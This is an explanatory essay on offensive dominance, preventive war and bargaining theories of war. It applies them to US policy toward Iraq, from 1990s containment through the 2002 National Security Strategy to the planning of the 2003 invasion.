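# Offensive dominance, regime change and the 2003 Iraq War

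## What offensive dominance and preventive war mean

Offensive dominance is a strategy in which a dominant state uses its superior power to revise the international order in its own favour, by war if necessary. The term comes from *Unrest Assured*, a 2011 article by the political scientist Nuno Monteiro on why wars keep occurring in a world with a single great power. The US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the standard case because the world's strongest state went to war, with no attack on it imminent, to install a friendlier government and end a suspected weapons programme. Preventive war is an older idea, in which a state fights now to stop an adversary from becoming stronger later. The invasion combined the two, but a state can do either without the other.

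### One great power among many states

Monteiro built his theory for a unipolar world, meaning a system of independent states in which only one is a great power. He says the United States has held that position since the end of the Cold War. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth 2009) put American military spending in 2006 at $529 billion, which was 46 per cent of the world total and roughly 4 per cent of American GDP. China spent about $50 billion. Military reach mattered as much as spending, and Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) reported that eighteen countries had ocean-going war fleets and that the American fleet was larger than the other seventeen combined.

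None of this makes the United States an empire in the strict sense. An empire denies its parts the standing of independent states, while the states in a unipolar system are legally equal and run their own affairs. Monteiro uses "hegemony" for a system in which the strongest state can control how all the others behave abroad. The United States was well short of that in 2003, when China, France and Russia all opposed UN authorisation for the invasion, though none did much to stop it. Ikenberry and his co-authors use "unipolarity" to describe who holds the material resources, and "empire" and "hegemony" to describe political relationships. They treat how much influence the resources bring as a separate question.

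Ordinary usage is looser. Jervis (2006), in *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, observed that whether people called the United States a world leader or an empire depended on whether they liked its policy. He also thought the United States was not preserving the system it led, although common sense and most scholarship expect a dominant state to do so.

Monteiro sorts states by military capability to explain who fights whom when there is only one great power. The sole great power can defend itself and sustain a campaign in a distant region. A major power lacks that reach, but it has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out war of self-defence, so it can deter an attack by the sole great power. In practice, he puts every other nuclear-armed state in this group: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. All remaining states are minor powers,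 which cannot deter the sole great power.

Most minor powers accommodate it. A recalcitrant minor power resists, and has to do so alone because there is no second great power to protect it. After an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said, "We don't have a patron anymore."

Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*, debated these categories with Monteiro. Jeffrey Taliaferro complained that the categories ranked impoverished North Korea with China and left Japan and Germany among the minor powers. Monteiro conceded that the line was arbitrary but kept it to separate states that could hold off the United States from states that could not. Christopher Layne objected that any state that can reliably defend itself is a great power, which makes China one and means that the world is no longer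 unipolar. Monteiro answered that Washington did not have to worry about a Chinese military response when it decided to invade Afghanistan and Iraq. That seems right for the Iraq War, whatever the system is called today. Brooks (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, argued that the system was still unipolar, though with a smaller American lead than twenty years earlier.

### Three strategies toward the status quo

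Monteiro distinguishes three strategies that the most powerful state can choose from, based on how each treats the status quo. He defines the status quo as the combination of the world's existing borders, international alignments and distribution of power.

A state pursuing offensive dominance tries to revise at least one of those parts in its own favour. It might annex a neighbour's oil province to gain territory, though Monteiro expects conquest to be rare in an age of nationalism. It might also replace a hostile government with a friendly one to change an alignment, or destroy another state's weapons programme to shift the distribution of power. Monteiro's reading is that the United States sought a new alignment and a weaker Iraq. He does not list territory among its aims there.

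Defensive dominance means staying engaged in the world to keep all three parts as they are. It can involve war, as in 1991, when the coalition fought to restore the border that Iraq had erased by annexing Kuwait. Under the third strategy, disengagement, the sole great power stops defending the status quo and lets others change it. Monteiro counts a state as disengaged only if it gives up its alliances and security guarantees and brings its forces home. If it withdraws only partly, hostile minor powers will go on arming against it.

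A government can follow different strategies in different regions. In Monteiro's account, the United States practised defensive dominance almost everywhere between 1990 and 2001, but largely disengaged from Africa after it left Somalia in 1994. From late 2001 to 2005 it pursued offensive dominance in the Middle East while still defending the status quo in Europe and East Asia. Monteiro counts the overthrow of the Afghan government as part of the offensive strategy.

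Offence and defence can be hard to tell apart when a dispute is over weapons. Monteiro treats American opposition to North Korea's nuclear programme in the 1990s as defensive, since a North Korean bomb would have changed the distribution of power. By the same logic, a government could describe a war against a suspected weapons programme as a defence of the status quo. The Iraq War counts as offensive because the United States also sought a new Iraqi government with a new alignment.

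Monteiro argues that the most powerful state would still want more because it faces few constraints and sees a chance to get the most from its lead. He does not recommend offensive dominance. In his book, he argues that it would draw the United States into more wars than defensive dominance would, and that in regions with rising major powers it would push those powers to arm against the United States.

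### Preemptive attack and preventive war

Both preemption and prevention involve striking first, and politicians have good reason to blur them, since preemption is much easier to justify. A state preempts when it strikes an enemy that it believes is about to attack, for example by destroying bombers on the runway the night before they are due to take off. In a preventive war, no attack is imminent, and the attacker acts on a forecast about relative strength. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was a small-scale example of prevention, meant to keep Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons.

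The 1981 case comes from the political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, a 2011 essay that sums up the logic of prevention as "better now than later". In Levy's account, a preemptor does not want war but sees no choice, while a preventer wants war soon to avoid the risk of a worse one later. Levy calls a war preventive only if the threat is an adverse shift in relative military power. Other scholars include any grave future danger, such as a loss of prestige or a breakdown of international order, but Levy thinks this lumps together wars with different causes.

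Power shifts often happen without a war. Britain did not attack the United States when the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. Bismarck, whom Levy quotes, compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". Levy can think of no case in which the preventive motive alone caused a war, and he prefers to speak of a preventive motive rather than a preventive war.

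That caution matters for Iraq. Levy writes that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi nuclear capability as their main rationale for war in 1991 and especially in 2003. The rationale that leaders give the public may or may not be their actual reason for going to war.

### Why states fight when they could bargain

War is puzzling even when one side is sure to gain from winning it, because fighting destroys lives and wealth on both sides. Both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly what the war would have decided. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that anyone who explains war while treating governments as rational must identify what stopped them from reaching such a deal.

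In his illustration, two parties can split $100 by agreement or fight for it. Fighting costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything, so it is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to either side. Both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, both prefer to war any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This range exists because war is costly. The result assumes that the states are not risk-seeking and that they can divide the prize finely.

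Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states may fail to agree on a settlement within the range. One is private information, where a government knows things about its own forces and resolve that its opponent does not. Because the government has an incentive to bluff, its opponent discounts what it says. If each side in the example is certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both.

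The other is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot convince others that it will keep a promise once it would gain by breaking it. Preventive war is an example. Suppose, to put invented numbers on Fearon's model, that the prize is now $100 every year for ever, and that both sides value money a year away at 90 per cent of its face value, so the whole stream is worth $1,000 today. War costs each side $200, and the winner keeps the stream. The stronger state has a 90 per cent chance of winning this year, but its rival is growing, and from next year the odds will be even.

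If the stronger state fights now, it can expect 0.9 × $1,000 − $200 = $700. If it waits, war next year will be worth only $300 to it, so the rival will then be able to avoid war by giving it just $30 a year. Even if the rival hands over the entire $100 this year to avoid war, waiting is worth $100 + 0.9 × $300 = $370, so the stronger state attacks.

A better deal exists for both. If the rival took $25 a year permanently, the stronger state would have $750, which is more than war offers it, and the rival would have $250, where an immediate war would on average leave it $100 out of pocket. But next year the rival could demand $70, and no court or police force stands above states to hold it to $25. Fearon's general condition for attack is

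δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the power shift, *c*<sub>B</sub> is the declining state's cost of war measured in years of the prize, and δ is the weight it gives to next year. In the example the left side is 0.35 and the right side 0.02.

Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it has no reason to fear an invasion. Nobody in this account is misinformed or especially greedy. He interprets the 1991 war in the same way. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil.

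His model takes the coming power shift as given and visible to both sides, an assumption that Alexandre Debs and Monteiro dropped in their 2014 model of secret weapons programmes. His model is also not specific to unipolarity. Michael Beckley made that point against Monteiro in the exchange introduced by Wohlforth, arguing that strong states have always struggled to reassure weak enemies. He added that a sole great power has less reason than a Cold War superpower to care what minor powers do, so its promise to leave them alone might be easier to believe. The Iraq War counts against that last suggestion, because the United States invaded a minor power that had no great-power sponsor.

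### Why regime change is a special aim

Regime change, the removal of another state's government by an outside power, makes bargaining difficult for a different reason. A government that agrees to its own removal cannot collect or benefit from whatever it was promised in return. By contrast, a government that agrees to divide disputed territory, lease land across a border, or shrink a weapons programme in stages, under inspection, in return for trade or money, stays in office and can use what it receives.

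Fearon considers disputes that seem to allow no compromise, such as who sits on a throne. He doubts that they are inherently indivisible, since in principle rivals could take turns or one could buy the other out. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems. For example, a ruler might well trade power for money and a safe exile if he could be sure of keeping them, but in giving up power he would lose the army and police, his only means of enforcing the deal.

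War may be better for such a ruler than the alternative, even if he is unlikely to win. Monteiro makes the same point about any demand that threatens a weak state's security, since fighting will probably end in defeat but conceding makes the unwanted outcome certain. The ruler's own interests give him more reason to fight, because soldiers and citizens suffer most of the harm from a war that might save him. A demand can also ruin a leader while doing little harm to the country, which can outlive his government.

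The historical record supports this. In *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Haun (2015) examined thirty crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1918 to 2003. In 23 of them, the United States tried coercion, the use of threats or limited force to extract a concession. Coercion failed about half the time, most often because the demand threatened the weaker side's survival. It can also fail when the demand does not threaten survival. In 1990 Saddam Hussein refused to withdraw his army from Kuwait, although he could have done so and stayed in power.

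Haun argues in *Coercion, Survival, and War* that strong states demand things they are unlikely to get because a state confident of winning has little reason to settle for a small concession. If it loses little by making a threat and is uncertain how the target will respond, it can make a very large demand while it prepares to invade.

Demanding a government's removal also undermines other bargains with it. A government that believes its enemy wants to overthrow it will see its weapons as what keeps it in power, and an order to disarm as a first step toward its overthrow. The stronger state can promise to stop at disarmament, but it would lose less by breaking that promise once the weapons are gone.

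## From containing Iraq to the 2002 National Security Strategy, 1991–2002

When the Gulf War ended in February 1991, the United States wanted Iraq's government to give up its weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological arms) and wanted Saddam Hussein out of power. These goals were hard to combine. For a decade it pursued disarmament through containment, a policy of keeping Iraq too weak to threaten its neighbours, and hoped that Iraqis would remove Saddam themselves.

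President George H. W. Bush chose not to send his forces on to Baghdad in 1991. *Choosing Primacy* (2018), a study of his administration's declassified papers, attributes this partly to officials' belief that so heavy a defeat would lead the Iraqi army to overthrow Saddam. Bush was also unwilling to exceed the UN mandate and risk splitting the coalition, and nobody had drawn up plans for a military occupation. Shia in the south and Kurds in the north rose up after the war, but the generals rallied to Saddam because they saw him as the only man who could hold the country together. Washington stayed out, fearing that Iraq would become another Lebanon.

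### What containment was for

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991), adopted in April, set the ceasefire terms. Iraq had to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and to hand over any material usable in a nuclear weapon. It had fifteen days to declare what it owned. A UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would then inspect the declared sites, and any others it chose, and destroy or remove what it found. Long-term monitoring would follow, to detect any attempt to restart the weapons programmes.

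In return, the ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The Council set vaguer terms for the ban on selling civilian goods to Iraq, which it would review every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices". That ban already exempted medicine, and the Council now exempted food too. The arms embargo would stay in force until the Council decided otherwise.

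Sanctions had two purposes. Joseph Stieb's *The Regime Change Consensus*, a history of how American elites gave up on containment, describes them as a way to compel Saddam to cooperate with the inspectors. President Bill Clinton (1998) said that they denied Iraq the means to rebuild its forbidden weapons. These purposes conflict because sanctions pressure a government to comply only if it expects compliance to end them, but they keep it poor most reliably if they never end.

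The United States and its allies also imposed their own no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq, using aircraft to restrict the government's military movements after it had crushed the Kurdish and Shia revolts. They occasionally bombed Iraqi targets as punishment. *Legalism and Realism in the Gulf* (1998), published by MERIP, a research group critical of American policy in the Middle East, classed the zones and air strikes as unilateral, unlike the inspections and the two embargoes. According to Stieb, the whole package was also meant to create the conditions for Saddam's downfall, if possible.

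Containment disarmed Iraq more effectively than most people in Washington believed. According to MERIP, UNSCOM destroyed more Iraqi weapons than the coalition's firepower had in 1991.

### An offer that Washington would not honour

The Gulf War had devastated Iraq, and sanctions added to the hardship. Bombing had damaged or destroyed 17 of the country's 20 power plants, and without electricity Iraqis struggled to find clean water. In May 1991 a Harvard team forecast that at least 170,000 children under five would probably die of epidemic disease unless conditions improved dramatically. Saddam's government later manipulated international surveys to make the suffering look even worse than it was.

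*The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021), which draws on the files of Iraq's ruling Baath Party and on American and UN records, describes a July 1991 proposal by the UN envoy Sadruddin Aga Khan to let Iraq sell oil and buy civilian goods. All the money would pass through American banks, monitors would check where the goods went, and arms inspections would continue. Most of the Security Council liked the plan, but the United States blocked it because it would have let Saddam provide for his people and so rebuild his power. The American alternative, oil-for-food, put the UN in charge of the sales and the supplies. Saddam rejected it as a violation of sovereignty until 1996, when he accepted a version that gave him more control.

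The American refusal makes most sense if Saddam's removal mattered as much to Washington as his disarmament. In 1991 American and British diplomats said openly that he should go, which no UN resolution required. Clinton retreated from this in his first term. Stieb's chapter *The Long Watch* records that he made compliance with the inspectors, rather than Saddam's removal, the main condition for lifting sanctions. But by 1994 the CIA was running an operation to bring about a coup, and in 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that Iraqi compliance on weapons should end sanctions, a position that contradicted Resolution 687 on Iraqi exports.

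Saddam told his advisers more than once, "We can have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". If he believed that, he had little to gain from cooperating. This is the commitment problem Fearon described, and it was worse here because the stronger side was hardly even promising to stop at disarmament.

A firm promise might not have won Saddam over. Iraqi officials approached Clinton through intermediaries after his election in November 1992. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* treats this as a missed opportunity, but grants that Iraq provoked a military confrontation in January 1993 and tried to assassinate the elder Bush that April. In October 1994 Iraq moved 80,000 troops towards Kuwait. Congress later dated the start of Iraq's systematic obstruction of the inspectors to March 1996, a year before Albright's statement, so it cannot have started the obstruction.

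### 1998

Two events in 1998 pushed American policy further toward regime change. Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM on 5 August. In October Congress passed the *Iraq Liberation Act of 1998* (1998), with no dissenting votes in the Senate. The Act declared that the United States should support efforts to remove Saddam's government and promote a democratic replacement. It let the president give opposition groups up to $97 million in military equipment, services and training, along with $2 million for broadcasting. Its last section stated that, apart from that assistance, nothing in the Act authorised the use of American forces.

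These were modest means for toppling a government that had survived the 1991 war. When Clinton signed the Act, he said that help for the opposition would have to fit with the sanctions, the UN disarmament effort and what the opposition could use effectively. The United States now officially sought regime change, but in practice it still pursued containment.

In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days to punish its obstruction of weapons inspectors and damage its weapons facilities. The inspectors did not return until late 2002. According to MERIP's *The Politics of Consensus in the Gulf* (2000), the strikes destroyed what was left of international agreement on Iraq. Russia recalled its ambassador from Washington. France had begun to pull out of the no-fly patrols in 1996, the same year that Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia refused to let American aircraft use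 their bases for a strike that was ready to launch. Meanwhile, Saddam was making money from corruption in the oil-for-food programme. In July 2001 British intelligence reported that he believed his position was the strongest it had been since the Gulf War.

Whether containment failed is still disputed. Iraq remained poor and militarily weak, and it had given up its weapons of mass destruction, though American officials did not know it. Alterman, in *Coercive Diplomacy against Iraq, 1990–98*, found that past efforts had achieved something but that sanctions were visibly weakening by the early 2000s. Stieb shows that by then most of the American political class had given up on containment. Its critics argued that Saddam's total control of the country left outsiders no leverage to moderate or remove him, and that he would rearm as soon as sanctions collapsed. Few of them called for an invasion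 before 2001. A minority, including the elder Bush's national security adviser Brent Scowcroft and the political scientist John Mearsheimer, thought that a repaired containment policy would be enough.

Both sides could accept that Iraq was weak, but they disagreed about whether it would stay weak. A government that expects an adversary to recover has a preventive motive in Levy's sense, even while its current policy is working.

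### The Guidance of 1992

While some officials worked on Iraq, others in the Pentagon were deciding how the United States should use its new lead over other countries. Early in 1992, the office of Paul Wolfowitz, the under secretary of defense for policy, drafted the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that tells the armed services what to plan and budget for. Someone leaked the draft, and *The New York Times* printed long extracts on 8 March.

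The most notorious sentence in the 1992 draft Defense Planning Guidance begins, "Our first objective is to prevent the reemergence of a new rival". The sentence ends there in the most widely circulated version, including Frontline's *Excerpts from 1992 Draft 'Defense Planning Guidance'*. The fuller text in MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992) defines the rival as one posing a threat on the scale of the former Soviet Union. To prevent this, the United States would keep any hostile power from dominating a region rich enough to support a world power. The drafters named Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet territory and Southwest Asia, which includes the Persian Gulf.

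The 1992 draft Defense Planning Guidance proposed to discourage potential rivals rather than attack them. The United States would look after the interests of the advanced industrial countries well enough that they would accept American leadership, and would keep a military lead that discouraged anyone from "even aspiring to a larger regional or global role". It would work with coalitions but had to be able to act alone. The draft used scenarios, mainly involving Iraq and North Korea, to show what forces the country needed.

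Critics on the left and right objected to the February draft at once. Senator Joseph Biden called it "literally a Pax Americana", and Patrick Buchanan, then running for the Republican nomination, saw it as a formula for endless intervention. Allies such as Germany and Japan could conclude that it counted them as future competitors. Lewis Libby, an aide to Wolfowitz, rewrote the text for the Pentagon without the phrase about a new rival. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney published the result in January 1993, and Wolfowitz assured him that it kept the substance he had liked in the draft.

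*Choosing Primacy* makes a good case that the draft was blunt rather than radical. The White House approved the revised version with only minor edits, and the elder Bush endorsed its approach in his last National Security Strategy. Clinton's campaign had mocked the draft, but his administration then kept forces able to win two regional wars at nearly the same time. The United States still accounted for about 35 to 40 per cent of world military spending.

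In Monteiro's terms, most of the Guidance is defensive dominance, since its chief aim was to preserve the distribution of power. The exception is its call to spread democratic government and open markets. The later doctrine of striking first is also hard to find in it. The National Security Archive obtained the drafts and, in *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), found that the declassified passages never use the word "preempt", although one document has a phrase about "disarming capabilities to destroy" just before a censored gap. The journalist James Mann has argued that the Guidance supplied the rationale for the Iraq War. If so, the rationale was not enough by itself, because two administrations held these views for most of a decade and left Saddam in power.

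### What 11 September changed

George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and at first changed little. According to Congressional Digest's *Recent Action Authorizing Military Force Against Iraq* (2002), the harder line on Iraq came after al-Qaeda, the Islamist terrorist network, attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001.

According to Stieb, the attacks changed how senior officials judged risk. They were shocked and felt personally responsible for stopping the next attack, and the public was now willing to support a large war. The attacks had not made Iraq stronger, and the administration produced little new evidence about its weapons. Wolfowitz, by then deputy secretary of defense, and others who had long wanted Saddam gone pressed the argument that a hostile state might give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. The president accepted it by late 2001 or early 2002. Secretary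 of State Colin Powell and others who might have resisted had already lost much of their faith in containment, and they argued more about how to bring about regime change than about whether to do it.

The president made the argument public on 1 June 2002 in his *Graduation Speech at West Point* (2002), delivered at the US Army's academy. He said that past enemies had needed great armies to endanger America, but the September attackers had spent less than the price of a tank. He argued that the threat of retaliation could not deter terrorist networks with no country or citizens to defend, and that containment could not work against "unbalanced dictators" who might fire weapons of mass destruction on missiles or secretly give them to terrorists. He warned that "if we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long."

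Bush allowed that the older strategies still applied in some cases. He did not name Iraq, but *Bush's Big Speech*, a sympathetic column in the Washington Examiner, took him to mean Iraq. According to *Bush and Preventive War* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, all presidents had reserved the right to preempt an imminent threat, but Bush also claimed a new right to disarm an enemy that might threaten the United States in the future.

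### The argument of the 2002 Strategy

The administration set out the full case that September in *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002), a report that presidents send to Congress. Most of it concerns alliances, trade, aid and regional disputes. The argument for striking first takes up a few pages of the chapter on weapons of mass destruction.

The 2002 strategy's chapter on weapons of mass destruction begins with the claim that a small number of "rogue states" emerged in the 1990s. The administration defined them by five traits: they brutalise their own people, ignore international law, seek advanced weapons, sponsor terrorism and hate the United States. The chapter names Iraq and North Korea. The stated proof of Iraq's nuclear and biological ambitions dated from the Gulf War, eleven years earlier. The chapter adds that terrorists were seeking the same weapons.

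The 2002 National Security Strategy next argued that deterrence might fail against such enemies. In its account, the Soviet Union had been cautious and broadly content with the status quo, and had treated nuclear weapons as a last resort. Leaders of rogue states were readier to gamble with their people's lives and saw these weapons as "weapons of choice". Terrorists who sought martyrdom and had no territory offered nothing to retaliate against. The administration wrote only that deterrence was "less likely to work" on the leaders of rogue states, but it stated categorically that deterrence would not work on terrorists.

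Lawyers had usually accepted a first strike only when an attack was visibly on its way, with armies, navies or air forces mobilising. An enemy that can hide a weapon, deliver it covertly and use it without warning may never give that sign. The administration therefore concluded that the concept of an imminent threat had to be adapted to the abilities and aims of modern enemies. It argued that the graver the danger, the stronger the case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

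The reasoning is coherent for a terrorist group that has attacked before and has announced that it will do so again. For states, it depends on combining two different fears. One is that a state will launch a surprise attack or pass a weapon to terrorists. The other is blackmail. The administration warned that rogue states could use these weapons to keep the United States from stopping aggression against their neighbours, and that they saw them as the best answer to American conventional superiority. This second fear doesn't depend on an attack on America. It is the fear of a power shift that would leave Washington with less freedom to act, which closely matches Levy's definition of a preventive motive, though calling the response preemption hides this.

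If weapons are easy to hide, a government has more reason to act before it sees them, but its intelligence about them is also less reliable. The Bush administration responded by promising better intelligence, but it gave no rule for acting when the intelligence was poor.

The claim that a greater threat makes inaction riskier is true but incomplete, because a government facing overthrow has little left to lose and may attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving a hostile state alone carries a 2 per cent chance of an attack costing $5 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so a war that removed the danger for $60 billion would be worth it. But if the war itself carried a 1 per cent chance of provoking the same attack, its expected cost would be $110 billion, and waiting would be cheaper. The administration promised to weigh the consequences of its actions, but it wrote much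 less about the risks of war than about the risks of delay.

### Keeping the lead and changing the world

In a separate passage in the last chapter, the administration called for forces strong enough to dissuade potential adversaries from a build-up "in hopes of surpassing, or equaling, the power of the United States". This repeated the aim of the 1992 Guidance in calmer words. The administration planned to use spending, technology and bases abroad to achieve it. At West Point, Bush had explained the idea as keeping military strength "beyond challenge", so that arms races became pointless and great powers competed in trade instead.

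This passage is not a threat of war against any country that caught up with the United States, though readers sometimes confuse it with the one on preemption. The administration reserved striking first for terrorists and rogue states. It described Russia, India and China mainly as partners, though it complained that China's pursuit of advanced weapons was an "outdated path" that would hold the country back.

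Dissuading competitors is the 2002 Strategy's clearest attempt to preserve the distribution of power. By Monteiro's reasoning about North Korea, stopping a rogue state from getting its first nuclear weapon also preserves it. Destroying a state's existing arsenal would revise the distribution in America's favour, and the Strategy's language about eliminating threats is broad enough to cover this too.

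The openly revisionist passages are about politics. In his cover letter, Bush promised to bring democracy, free markets and free trade "to every corner of the world". But the methods listed are diplomacy, aid and support for people who struggle without violence, and the chapter on weapons does not call for the overthrow of any government. Bush had also said at West Point that America could not impose its model. The Strategy makes a case for preventive force in one chapter and sets out an ambition to spread democracy in another. Invading Iraq to install a new government would combine the two, but the document does not explain when that would be justified.

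### Objections and replies

Steinberg, O'Hanlon and Rice (2002) published the fullest early criticism in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, three months before the invasion. James Steinberg and Susan Rice had served under Clinton. The three accepted that terrorist groups were a fair target, since a group's record and declared aims could substitute for evidence of an imminent attack. They objected that the administration had stretched "preemption" to include preventive war against states.

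Critics of the 2002 National Security Strategy thought it had given up too soon on deterring states. North Korea might have had one or two nuclear weapons for a decade and had not gone on the offensive. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 after the United States had been unclear about whether it would defend the country. Once Washington made its position clear, he attacked no other American ally in the region. He was unlikely to stake his survival on a terrorist group he could not control. The critics also quoted Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, who had written in 2000 that such regimes could never use these weapons without being obliterated in retaliation.

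Steinberg and colleagues conceded that this does not remove the fear of blackmail. A nuclear-armed Saddam might have seized Kuwaiti oil fields or attacked the Kurds, trusting his weapons to deter the United States from intervening. They agreed that he was too dangerous to be allowed a bomb, but argued that the United States did not need a general doctrine to enforce Iraq's disarmament, because the UN had already ordered it in 1991 and again in November 2002.

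They found the doctrine too vague on its most important points. The administration had not distinguished between destroying dangerous weapons and overthrowing a dangerous government, although overthrowing a government is far more disruptive and could provoke the very attack it was meant to prevent. Nor had it said how grave or likely a threat must be to justify military action. Condoleezza Rice set some limits in a speech that October, saying that other remedies must come first and that "the risks of waiting must far outweigh the risks of action". They welcomed these limits, although the American government would still be the one judging the risks.

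The other worry was that countries such as India and Russia would imitate American preemption. India had come close to attacking Pakistan earlier in 2002 over terrorism in Kashmir, and its finance minister, Jaswant Singh, welcomed the new American emphasis on preemption. Russia was threatening Georgia over Chechen fighters. Steinberg and colleagues thought the policy would make it harder for Washington to urge restraint on countries already close to war, though they did not expect any country to start a war merely because Washington had provided an excuse. Announcing the policy would also warn targets to hide what they had.

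Defenders could reply that little of this was new except the threat. International law had long allowed a state to act before it was attacked. The United States had also acted preventively, as the critics admitted, citing the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the invasion of Grenada in 1983. In 1994 Secretary of Defense William Perry had said that the United States would not allow North Korea a nuclear arsenal, and fear of a strike may have helped produce that year's agreement to cap its programme. An open doctrine might deter others in the same way. These precedents show that Washington had thought this way before, but not that other states accepted such action as lawful. Many governments had condemned Israel for bombing the Iraqi reactor in 1981.

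### The legal standard

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states from using force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise it, and Article 51 recognises the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state must wait until an attack has begun. Many lawyers, especially in the United States and Britain, read "inherent" as preserving an older customary right to act slightly sooner.

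The usual statement of that older right comes from the *Caroline* affair. In December 1837 a British force crossed from Canada into American waters and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying Canadian rebels. Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote in 1841 that to justify this Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the force used was proportionate to the need.

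Preemption in the ordinary sense can pass Webster's test. The 2002 doctrine could not, at least where states were concerned, because a government that does not know when or where an attack will come can hardly show that it has no time left to deliberate. The administration had also promised to "always proceed deliberately". Its lawyers could argue that Webster was writing about a steamboat, and that a rule built around visible preparations gives little protection against a hidden nuclear weapon. But that is an argument for changing the law, and a panel of senior statesmen appointed by the UN secretary-general considered and rejected such a change in 2004. The panel accepted force against an imminent attack but told states to take evidence of more distant dangers to the Security Council, reasoning that if one country had a right to strike preventively, every country would have it.

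The Bush administration also kept its position. Its next National Security Strategy, in March 2006, said that the place of preemption "remains the same" and again refused to rule out using force before an attack whose time and place were uncertain. By then the administration had acknowledged that the pre-war estimates of Iraq's weapons stockpiles were wrong. It promised better intelligence, added that some uncertainty about hidden programmes would always remain, and blamed Saddam for bluffing.

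## The decision to invade Iraq, 2002–2003

When the Bush administration published its National Security Strategy in September 2002, the Pentagon had been preparing for war with Iraq for ten months. On 21 November 2001, President Bush had told Donald Rumsfeld, his secretary of defense, to start updating the war plans and to keep the work secret. Between the strategy's publication and the start of the invasion on 20 March 2003, Congress authorised the use of force, UN inspectors returned to Iraq, and the American intelligence agencies wrote a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons that turned out to be wrong on almost every point.

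### Planning the war

The National Security Archive's *The Iraq War -- Part I* (2010) includes a memo that Rumsfeld wrote six weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001. He warned that within a few years the United States would "undoubtedly have to confront a Saddam armed with nuclear weapons", and added that removing Saddam would leave the country in a "much-improved position in the region and elsewhere". The warning expresses a preventive motive, while the hope of a better position is typical of offensive dominance.

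On 21 September 2001 the CIA told Bush and his senior advisers that it had no evidence linking Iraq to the 11 September attacks, but planning for Iraq went ahead. On 27 November Rumsfeld flew to Florida to see General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in the Middle East. In his notes for the meeting, which open with "Focus on WMD", Rumsfeld called for the "decapitation" of Iraq's government. He also listed events that could start a war, such as an Iraqi move against the Kurds, a newly discovered link to the attacks, or a dispute over weapons inspections, and wrote "Start now thinking about inspection demands".

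Joyce Battle, who edited the documents for the National Security Archive, concludes that Bush came into office intending to overthrow Saddam. The notes show that the Pentagon was treating inspections as a possible occasion for war a year before any inspector returned. They don't prove that Bush had already decided on war, since armed forces routinely plan for wars that never happen.

Rumsfeld wanted a smaller and faster invasion than his generals did. *Top Secret Polo Step*, Battle and Blanton's collection of declassified briefing slides, reports that the existing plan called for more than 380,000 troops. In late 2001 the Joint Chiefs of Staff showed Rumsfeld a version with around 500,000, who would take seven months to deploy, and he rejected it. Franks offered Bush a plan for 275,000 in December, and by April 2002 the plan was to start the war with 180,000. Another version, in May, allowed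 the war to start with air strikes and two army brigades while the other troops were still on their way. The commanders went back to a larger opening force in December 2002.

None of this was public. By 21 May 2002 Franks had briefed Bush on an invasion plan at least four times, but when a reporter asked him that day how many troops an invasion would take, he replied that his boss had not yet asked him for a plan.

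Secretary of State Colin Powell, who had doubts about an invasion, warned Bush on 5 August that it would make him "the proud owner of 25 million people". Powell and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, persuaded Bush to take the matter to the United Nations first, which also gave the armed forces more time to prepare.

### Cheney's argument against waiting

Dick Cheney, by then vice president, made the fullest early public case for war on 26 August 2002. He told an audience of veterans that there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction and was amassing them for use against the United States and its allies (White House, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention*, 2002). He expected Saddam to have nuclear weapons "fairly soon", and argued that Saddam could then try to dominate the Middle East and its oil, and could blackmail the United States.

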